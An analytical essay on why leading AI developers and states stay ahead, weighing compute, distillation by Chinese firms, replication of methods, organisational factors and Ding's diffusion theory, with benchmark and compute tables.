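DeepSeek had much of its compute before it had AI models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that High-Flyer had 100 graphics processors in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, so revenue from AI models can't have paid for them. But according to CSIS, four other Chinese companies had comparable numbers of chips when High-Flyer built its two data centres, and none of them made R1. Early access to compute may have been necessary for making R1, but it wasn't enough.

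To separate cause from effect, we need changes in compute that don't depend on the quality of a developer's models. The new rental limits could provide one. If compute drives capability, Chinese developers that rented heavily abroad should fall behind those that own their chips or rent them in China, even if their earlier models were equally good. The difference should appear only in models developed after they lost access. If both groups keep improving at the same pace for a year or more despite a real loss of compute, the economic explanation would be much weaker. The comparison should use companies that relied on distillation to a similar degree, because American developers tightened their defences against it at about the same time.

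Records of each developer's total research compute over several years would also help. Spending should rise before scores improve if compute is the cause, and afterwards if success mainly attracts money. Both patterns may exist, and their relative size would show how much of the lead compute explains. Denain and Wu expect OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to disclose more about their compute spending when they list their shares. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops Grok, so its accounts could show whether xAI really spent less on experiments than its rivals.

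## Explaining why followers stay close

If compute alone decided capability, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by 10 to 17 months, but Chinese developers have trailed by about seven months. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers three ways a developer could get more out of fewer chips. It could invent better methods than the leader, replicate methods the leader has found, or train on the output of the leader's models. He asks whether each helps the follower more than the leader, because a method that doubles what both get from their chips would leave a tenfold gap in effective compute unchanged.

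### Inventing better methods

DeepSeek has invented several methods that save compute. Its multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to process a long text. Its group relative policy optimisation reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so the developer doesn't have to train a second model to judge them. According to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI, Chinese developers lead the world in this kind of research.

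China also has many talented researchers. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees there, and that a growing number stay to work. Ho still thinks American developers probably have the best talent, because they pay more and because the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States.

Chinese inventions do little to close the gap, because American developers can use them too. Published research may help the United States more than China, since DeepSeek publishes its methods and weights while OpenAI said little about how o1 worked. ChinaTalk adds that American inventions far outnumber Chinese ones. It would also take an enormous advance to make up for having a tenth of the compute. Ho suggests reasoning models as a possible example, but OpenAI invented those. Faster invention therefore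 doesn't explain the short lag, although it is the only one of the three routes that could put a follower ahead.

### Replicating known methods

A follower can skip much of the search for a method by copying one that works. Economists use the term "spillover" for knowledge that rivals gain without paying the full cost of discovering it. Some of this knowledge spreads through papers and through researchers who change jobs. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that an important secret about training can fit into a single sentence, and that researchers often take such secrets to a new employer. Rivals also learn from a finished product that something is possible, so they know their own effort is likely to succeed.

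AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, gives an idea of how much such knowledge helps. Within seven months of its debut, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew AlphaFold 2's broad design but not its exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper. On proteins from a 2020 competition, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. By Ho's rough estimate, RoseTTAFold also used half the training compute, so some of the gap may come from the smaller training run and some from details the team didn't know.

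Competitors copied reasoning models even faster. Several developers had their own within months of o1, and some used several times less training compute. Ho has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the approach in about two weeks. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls arguing for months with people who were sure o1 relied on something elaborate, such as tree search. DeepSeek then got R1 to work with fairly simple reinforcement learning.

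OpenAI tried to keep o1 secret. Employees could discuss the project only with colleagues who had clearance for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. These rules may have protected the details, but once OpenAI released o1, it couldn't hide that reasoning models worked.

Ho doubts that replication helps followers much more than leaders, because leaders copy too. Some researchers have left OpenAI for poorer companies such as France's Mistral AI, but others leave universities for the richest developers. Still, leaders and followers don't necessarily benefit equally, because a developer that is behind has more to learn. This is why copying in Gan's model closes a share of the gap rather than a fixed number of points.

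Replication still takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, while the leader kept advancing. Followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai also still pay for many of their own experiments. Ho cites an economics paper which found that when other firms working on similar technology spend 10% more on research, a firm's market value rises by 2–3%. He admits that market value isn't capability, but the effect looks too small to cancel a tenfold gap.

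Waiting also makes some inputs cheaper. Frontier developers pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic checks. Months later, sellers often offer the same material more widely and for far less. In ChinaTalk's example of two identical developers, the one that waits pays a tenth of the price for the same training and can spend the savings on something else. This advantage passes Ho's test, because a leader that waited for the discount would give up its lead.

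### Training on the leader's models

Distillation passes the test most clearly, because the leader has no better model to learn from. A follower that trains on the leader's finished solutions avoids much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which the leader has to do itself.

Developers routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its small Gemini Flash models. The dispute is about companies that train competing models on a rival's output, which breaks the American developers' terms of service.

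DeepSeek tested distillation from its own R1 by training several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 800,000 examples, about four billion tokens. Ho reports the results on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
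| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes within ten percentage points of R1 on every test. The two models need similar amounts of computation per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

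The smallest student keeps much less of R1's ability. It scores 34% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Its 84% on MATH looks closer to R1's score mainly because R1 is already close to 100%. R1's odds of solving a MATH problem are about seven times the small model's, compared with ten times on AIME.

The table doesn't show how much the students gained, because it leaves out their scores before distillation. Hindustan Times reports that in one case the 800,000 examples raised a small model's score on a popular mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Ho converted the students' gains into pre-training compute and found them equivalent to a severalfold increase on GPQA Diamond and at least a hundredfold increase on MATH. Such different estimates for the same models suggest that a single benchmark is a poor guide to how much distillation helps.

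Ho guesses that distillation can save compute "several-fold" across a broad range of skills, but doubts that it can save tenfold. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. People preferred GPT-5's answers to those of GPT-5 mini, a distilled and probably much smaller model, only 56% of the time. But OpenAI's mini models do clearly worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test knowledge.

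### From months to a multiple of compute

IFP estimated that distillation lets followers recover about half of the 13-month lead that compute alone should give American developers. A lead in months is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, so recovering half of the lead from a 16-fold compute advantage is equivalent to having 16^(6.5/13), or 4, times as much effective compute, whatever the growth rate.

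A factor of four is consistent with Ho's "several-fold", but the two estimates aren't independent, because both rely on DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington research group, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Applied to the current gap of three to six months reported by Hindustan Times, his estimate is a little lower than IFP's.

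A factor of four may be too high. If compute alone would give the United States a lead of 13 months and the actual gap is seven, everything that Chinese developers learn from American ones is worth six months, or a factor of 3.6. If ChinaTalk is right to add two months for withheld models, the gap is nine months, the learning is worth only four, and the factor falls to 2.3. That factor would have to cover replication and cheaper data as well as distillation. Four could still be right if compute alone would give the United States a lead of more than 13 months.

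### How much Chinese companies distil

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher figures for five companies. The daily rates below are simple averages.

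| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges. The totals can mislead because they cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. The counts are Anthropic's own. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

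The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests an exchange contains about 10,000 tokens. At that length, Alibaba's exchanges would hold 1.5 trillion tokens, compared with the four billion DeepSeek used to distil R1. Companies also use Claude to check and clean their data, so not every exchange becomes a training example, but Alibaba still had plenty of material.

Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its requests to the new model. This fits a structural explanation of the American lead, in which a follower has to keep copying because what it copies loses value when the leader's next model arrives.

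Measuring the benefit of distillation is much harder than counting exchanges. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, explains that a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of distillation. Chinese models do relatively well on coding and poorly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, but that may be because coding is easier to distil or because Chinese developers care more about it.

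CNAS argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't run these campaigns unless they were worthwhile. This is a good reason to think the benefit exceeds the cost, but the benefit could still be one month or six.

### Why distillation isn't the whole explanation

People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation matters. In The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a US official says Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

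Independent analysts are closer to the second view. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) strongly criticises the practice but calls its role "not decisive".

A follower also needs its own reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that to reason well in many kinds of task, a model usually has to learn from its own attempts on a large scale. Distillation makes this training more productive, because a distilled model can already solve some of the problems and so has successes to learn from. But the follower still has to build the training environments and get the chips.

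Some American companies also copy from Chinese models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American developer Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The leading American developers probably gain little from training on the output of weaker models, but American companies further behind can benefit from Chinese models, as Chinese companies do from American ones.

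The American developers that supply much of the evidence on distillation have an interest in high estimates of its effect. US officials think unauthorised distillation costs the developers billions of dollars in annual profit, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Anthropic also uses distillation to defend export controls, arguing that Chinese progress seems to prove the controls ineffective only because people overlook how much of that progress depends on American models.

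Chinese developers have the opposite interest, since the US government has threatened sanctions over distillation. Anthropic's new defences may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, which suggests that it believes its own argument. But it might accept that cost just to avoid losing customers to cheaper copies.

### Catching up and overtaking

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned the company's AI division from distilling any outside model. The Chinese news outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and would make it hard to pull ahead. The Information reported a different but compatible motive, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.

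AI Under Heaven adds that ByteDance had already banned distilling closed-weight models in 2023. Formally, the new rule only extends the ban to open-weight models, but Zhang's reported argument was about Claude, which is closed. Perhaps employees hadn't followed the old rule, or he was describing the Chinese industry in general.

Gan's model supports part of Zhang's argument. In the model, a follower that catches up with the leader has nothing left to copy, so it can move ahead only if its own research is faster than the leader's.

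But a company can copy and do research at the same time, for example by improving a distilled model with its own reinforcement learning. Ho also points out that catching up makes overtaking easier later, because a follower that is already close needs a smaller breakthrough.

The case against distillation therefore depends on whether it crowds out original research. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese labs had distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure, "just to be fast". CNAS notes that China's industry for expert-made data and reinforcement-learning environments is relatively undeveloped, which may mean that developers rely on American models instead. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had used o1's answers to train a Qwen model, warned in 2024 that too much distillation could stifle original work. AI Under Heaven makes a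 similar argument, comparing distillation to Soviet copying of American chips.

This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that giving up distillation would help. Suppose the leader's research gains one point a month more than the follower's, but copying holds the gap at ten points. If the follower stops copying and this halves its research disadvantage, the gap grows by half a point a month without limit. Giving up copying helps the follower in the long run only if its own research becomes at least nearly as fast as the leader's.

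Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance's decision was causing it to fall behind. The company has other income, so it can offer weaker models for a while. This would be much harder for a startup that depends on selling access to its models.

### The defences of autumn 2026

American developers have concentrated on protecting their models' reasoning, the intermediate steps that can contain information the final answer leaves out. On 12 October, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. In an internal test described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2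 Astra.

Both companies evaluated their own defences. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long its measures will withstand new techniques. Honest customers also bear some of the cost. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, and it says fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests trigger them.

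Customers still need to see a model's answers and, when it works as a coding agent, its code and many of its actions. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers can learn a lot about coding from this output alone, because they can test the code and then continue with their own reinforcement learning. CNAS notes that when one Chinese developer distils an American model and releases the result with open weights, its competitors can distil from that release.

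Even a 99% cut might leave a useful amount of data. If it applied to all of Alibaba's estimated 1.5 trillion tokens, 15 billion would remain, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's figure covers reasoning tokens, and matching a frontier model takes far more data than training those smaller models did.

The effect on Chinese models is still unclear. Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek must now deal with the loss of visible reasoning. But Chinese developers could have trained the models they released in November on data collected before the new defences, so those models are weak evidence of how well the defences work.

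## Explaining leads between developers by how they are organised

Individual AI models lose first place quickly, but the lead stays among a few developers. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led the ECI between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's 352-day lead, and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. By Epoch's September scores, which also give 17 leaders, OpenAI made 12 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI replaced its own model, and it held first place for about 80% of the period. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more compute on each answer, give it extra chances to set a record, but excluding them doesn't change which developer led at any time.

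This pattern favours structural explanations, although an artefact such as a new method can still matter for a while. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together held first place for 194 days, when few rivals had reasoning models, until Google overtook them with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. If OpenAI's lead had rested only on the new method, there would have been no particular reason to expect the company to regain it, but it did so within weeks.

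### How far behind each developer has been

The table uses Epoch AI's September scores. For each developer, it shows the number of months since a competitor first released a model better than that developer's best public one. This gives the lower end of the bracket.

| Developer | End of 2024 | June 2025 | End of 2025 | June 2026 | 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
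| Anthropic | 3.6 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| xAI | 3.6 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Meta | 6.4 | 9.6 | 15.6 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | 3.6 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |

Small differences in score can change these lags a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97, just below GPT-5's 150. With 0.04 more points, Anthropic's lag at the end of 2025 would have been 2.8 months instead of 4.8. Anthropic's lead in 2026 is also within the margin of error, since Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in the September scores and was 0.3 points behind it in an earlier edition. The large swings for Meta, Google and DeepSeek are harder to attribute to small differences in score.

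### What compute leaves unexplained

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The formula for converting a compute ratio into months then gives each developer's expected lag behind OpenAI, which had the most compute. The lower figure assumes effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the higher figure assumes it grows fivefold.

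| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Expected lag (months) | Lag at end of 2025 | Lag in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 0.4–0.7 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.7–2.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 2.5–4.2 | 15.6 | 7.4 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 4.6–7.8 | 8.5 | 7.4 |

xAI is roughly where its compute would put it. Meta was about a year further behind than expected at the end of 2025. Google matched the formula almost exactly in December and missed it by six months in June, while Anthropic drew level with OpenAI on two-thirds of the compute.

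Some of these misses may come from the estimates. Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI labs, cloud customers and other products, and Epoch doesn't know the split. Google DeepMind could have had as few as 1.0 million H100 equivalents, but that would still predict a lag of only about two to four months. The lower estimate for Meta, 0.6 million, would predict a lag of up to eight months, enough to explain its lag in June but not in December.

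The figures also combine compute for research with compute for serving customers. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve its roughly one billion users. Anthropic could have matched OpenAI's research compute by giving research 73% of its own compute, so Anthropic's rise may reflect how the two companies divided their chips rather than how well their researchers used them.

### Making the factors precise enough to test

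People who explain such differences by "culture" or "focus" rarely say what they would expect to observe. But each of the usual factors can be restated as something an observer could record before a model comes out.

| Factor | What to record |
|---|---|
| Concentration of compute | Share of research compute going to the largest project |
| Speed of the experiment cycle | Median days from proposing an experiment to acting on the result |
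| Tacit know-how | Share of the people who trained the last flagship model and are working on the next |
| Hiring and retention | Share of job offers accepted, and share of senior researchers who stay a year |
| Freedom from product demands | Share of compute and research staff not committed to current products |
| Leadership's choice of bets | Share of the budget committed to a named direction by a given date |

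Tacit know-how is knowledge that people can use but can't fully write down, such as a sense of when a training run is about to go wrong. Whether it gives a developer a lasting advantage depends on how easily rivals can absorb it.

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave the standard account of this problem in *Absorptive Capacity*. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use, and argue that it depends mostly on what the firm already knows about the subject. They draw partly on evidence from psychology, such as the finding that students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned Pascal. A firm's own research therefore produces new results and also makes the firm better at using other people's. A firm that doesn't invest early may be unable to catch up later,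 because it can't understand what it reads.

This helps explain why MiniMax and Z.ai pay for so many experiments even though they could read about the leaders' results. In Gan's model, greater absorptive capacity would mean a higher *δ*, the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If two followers' own research is equally fast but one has twice the *δ*, that one settles half as far behind the leader as the other.

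Cohen and Levinthal also argue that a firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' individual capacities. It also depends on whether knowledge passes from the person who finds it to the team that can use it, and on people knowing who can help with what. A company that hires a rival's researcher gets that person's knowledge but not the colleagues who made it useful. This is a reason to expect organisational advantages to last, though some training secrets can be explained in a sentence and used without such a network.

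But keeping a team together can also do harm. A group with its own specialised language communicates well internally but may stop learning from outsiders, or reject ideas because they were "not invented here". Cohen and Levinthal cite research in which project groups talked less to outsiders the longer they had been together. High retention could therefore predict either a better or a worse model, and anyone who uses it as an explanation has to say in advance which they expect.

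### Developer efficiency after controlling for compute

The most direct statistical test comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

log odds of a correct answer = constant + *β* log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

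The score is on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and is corrected for guessing. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, the developer effect measures how much better a developer's models do than their compute and date predict, and the residual is what is particular to one model. Dividing a developer's effect by *β* and raising 10 to that power converts it into a multiple of compute. With *β* at 0.789, Microsoft's effect of 1.407 means its models do as well as a typical small developer's would with 60 times the compute.

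Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance and the developer explains 14%, while nearly half is specific to the individual model. Even within one developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th, so one excellent model is poor evidence that the organisation behind it is excellent.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute and conclude that developers without enough of it will probably fall behind. Their comparison runs from Llama 2 70B in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in 2025, over which training compute grew about 5,000-fold. But developers compete with others of their own time, and the five in Epoch's estimates differed by less than a factor of three in total compute, which corresponds to about 0.36 in log odds. The estimated effects for Meta and xAI differ by about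 the same amount. Compute can therefore explain most of the progress at the frontier while organisation still decides much of how developers rank in a given period.

The data are weakest for the developers that matter most here. OpenAI's estimated effect is equivalent to about ten times the compute of a small developer, but given the standard error, it could be anywhere from a fifth to more than 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain, partly because outsiders estimated the compute figures for large closed models. The study also leaves out reasoning models.

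The developer effect also includes better data and training on the output of a stronger model, so it isn't a pure measure of organisation. Microsoft achieved its high efficiency with small models that were never near the front. Its Phi-4 scored 131 on the ECI in December 2024, five days before o1 scored 142.7.

Compute and efficiency may also be hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that gains from better algorithms may depend on scale, and so have benefited developers with more compute. A large developer may then seem more skilled partly because it has enough compute to run methods at the scale where they work.

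### Meta

Meta was close to the front in July 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0 on the ECI, one point below the leader. Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, a level OpenAI had passed almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek had published its recipe for reasoning models in January, but Llama 4 was not a reasoning model. This may be a case of weak absorptive capacity, although Meta had only three months to change course.

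Meta then created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. Its first model, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 in April 2026. Meta's lag had grown to nearly 19 months, and the release cut it to less than five.

The timing fits the reorganisation having worked, but companies reorganise after unusually bad results, which tend to be followed by better ones whatever management does. Meta had also gone a year without a new entry in Epoch's table, so it could adopt a year of other developers' progress in one step. Since then Muse Spark has improved by 2.6 points in four months, or about eight points a year, compared with 14 at the frontier. That looks more like a recovery than a lasting increase in speed, though the scores are too uncertain to be sure.

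### Google

Google had the researchers who developed the Transformer and more than enough chips, but in May 2023 its best model in Epoch's table, PaLM 2-L, scored 114.7 on the ECI, while GPT-4 scored 126.2. Google had merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, that April. It first led the ECI almost two years after the merger, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and regained the lead in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, which held it for 23 days.

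The merged lab also trailed by more than six months in June 2026, so the merger alone can't explain both its success and its lag. After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, every Gemini model in the table until mid-August came from Google's smaller, cheaper Flash lines. Google may have put its products first, or a larger model may have fallen short of expectations or been kept inside the company. Each explanation implies something different about Google's organisation, but we can't tell which is right from public scores. By November Google was again competing for first place, with Gemini 4 Carbon.

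### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after its main rivals began. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.9, only 0.6 points below the leader. Evidently, a company with enough money could start late and still get close.

However, xAI seems to have used a lot of compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Grok 4's training at 5 × 10^26 operations and GPT-5's at 6.6 × 10^25, so xAI used more than seven times as much for a model that scored three points lower. Mertens and colleagues instead found slightly higher efficiency for xAI than for OpenAI, but they cover only earlier models and the difference is far smaller than the error.

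xAI's owner, SpaceX, has also begun renting some of its chips to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. If xAI were held back mainly by a shortage of compute, this would be a strange decision. It suggests that its rivals could get more value from the chips than xAI could, or that SpaceX preferred a reliable income.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the most commonly cited example of good organisation. *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reports that it had 100 to 150 engineers and guesses that they built R1 in four months at most. In *DeepSeek*, Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that the company had taken no outside funding and preferred to hire people with no more than five years' experience.

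They also translated notes from a closed meeting of Chinese researchers and investors on 26 January 2025, six days after R1 came out. Participants credited DeepSeek's culture and its decision to drop work such as multimodal models and concentrate on one goal. They thought DeepSeek had 10,000 older A100 chips and perhaps 3,000 H800s, and rejected a claim by Scale AI's chief executive that it had 50,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, far more computing power than DeepSeek had by either count.

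A much less flattering explanation from the same meeting was that R1 caught up quickly because the task "was not particularly difficult". If that is right, R1 is weak evidence about the effect of culture. The best counterargument is that several other Chinese companies had comparable numbers of chips and didn't make a model like R1. But DeepSeek's lag grew to more than ten months by June 2026. If its culture was still the same, something else must have changed, and its shortage of chips is an obvious candidate.

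Mertens and colleagues give DeepSeek the lowest efficiency of the ten major developers they name, only 2.3 times that of a small developer. They exclude R1, so the figure isn't a fair measure of that model. Their compute formula also multiplies training data by the number of weights. DeepSeek-V3, like R1, uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so the result depends heavily on whether the formula counts all the weights or only the active ones.

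### Good results and good management

In all four cases, people knew the result before they judged the organisation, which makes it easy to find a virtue behind every success. After R1, DeepSeek's narrow focus looked like discipline and its young staff like an advantage. If R1 had failed, people could have said that DeepSeek fell behind because its team was inexperienced and had too few projects.

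With enough factors to choose from, one will usually match the developers' capability ranking by chance. Three developers can be ranked in six ways, so even if six factors were independent of each other and had nothing to do with capability, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of them put the three in the right order.

The remedy is to write down a factor, its measure and the ranking it predicts before the next models come out, and then compare its success with simpler predictions. The five American developers form ten pairs. Their ECI ranking at the end of 2025 correctly predicted which would be ahead in June 2026 for seven of the ten, and Epoch's estimates of their compute for eight. Both put OpenAI and Google ahead of Anthropic. An organisational factor would have to get at least one of those pairs right without losing others, and do so repeatedly, since one good round could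 be luck. (The compute result is itself retrospective, because Epoch published its estimates in September.)

Some of the records for such a test now exist. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a forecaster could base a prediction on hiring data that nobody could adjust afterwards. It also tracks how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. That usage has been doubling about every month and may be a crude sign of faster experiments. Outsiders still can't see how developers divide compute between projects or how many of a model's builders work on its successor.

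Anthropic will become a less useful test case. Its spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it stays in front with as much compute as OpenAI, an organisational explanation for its lead will no longer be necessary. Meta and Google are better test cases because both already have the chips.

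## Explaining leads between states by institutions and adoption

The United States builds the best AI models but ranks 21st in the share of people who use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3% of working-age Americans used it in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates, which ranked first.

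Having the best model and using good models widely may also have different causes. One company with enough chips and researchers can build a frontier model, but wide use requires changes in thousands of offices, factories and hospitals. It therefore depends on things no developer controls, such as what the country's engineers know.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the wide use of new technologies matters more for a country's long-run growth than inventing them. His testimony to a US congressional commission, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023), distinguishes innovation capacity, a state's ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. (Gan uses "diffusion" differently, for a follower's learning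 from the leader.) To show that countries can do well with other people's inventions, Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad.

### Three industrial revolutions

The standard explanation for why technological revolutions lift some states above others is the leading-sector account, in which a state rises by dominating innovation in new, fast-growing industries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding proposes a different mechanism, based on general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer. These keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. They raise national productivity only after many industries have adapted to them, which can take decades. In Ding's account, the state that gains most is the one whose "skill infrastructure", meaning its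 schools and technical associations, trains many ordinary engineers to apply the technology.

He tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions. In the first, British trade associations and mechanics' institutes, which held night lectures, supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories and applied basic chemical processes in many industries. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy, helped by degrees in computer science, and American productivity then surged in the 1990s.

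| Revolution | Ahead in the new industries | Ahead in spreading the general technology | Came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, to the early 19th century | Britain (textiles, steam engines) | Britain (mechanisation) | Britain |
| Second, to the First World War | Germany (chemicals) | United States (machine tools) | United States |
| Third, late 20th century | Japan (consumer electronics) | United States (computers) | United States |

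Only cases where the two accounts predict different leaders can help us decide between them. The first industrial revolution is little help, because Britain led in both respects. The second favours Ding's account, although Germany also overtook Britain, so dominating an industry may still have helped a country considerably. The third is the best evidence, because the leading-sector account predicted that Japan would overtake the United States, and Japan did not.

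However, the United States won in both of the deciding cases, so anything else that set it apart throughout the 20th century, such as its size, would fit them equally well. Ding also found a statistical link across many countries between training in software engineering and the spread of computers. This supports the first half of his argument, that skills spread technology, but the evidence for the second half, that spreading technology changes which state is most powerful, still comes mainly from the historical cases.

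### The critics and Ding's reply

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews of Ding's book and his response. One reviewer, David Kang, argues that Japan failed to catch up with America because it had too few people, and he also blames complacency and the failure to carry out economic reforms. He puts Japan's population in the 1990s at about a third of America's, so Japan would have needed three times America's income per head to match the American economy. Ding says about half, which is closer, but Japan would still have needed twice America's income per head. China has four times America's population, so by Kang's reasoning it needs only a quarter of America's income per head.

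Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He says Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its income per head reached about 85% of America's and its total output 71%. These figures can't both come from the same measure, because a country with half of America's population and 85% of its income per head has an economy about 43% as large. The 71% probably uses market exchange rates, which were very favourable to Japan at the time. Ding's claim that China, at 65% of American output, has further to go than Japan did at its peak depends on the same choice of measure.

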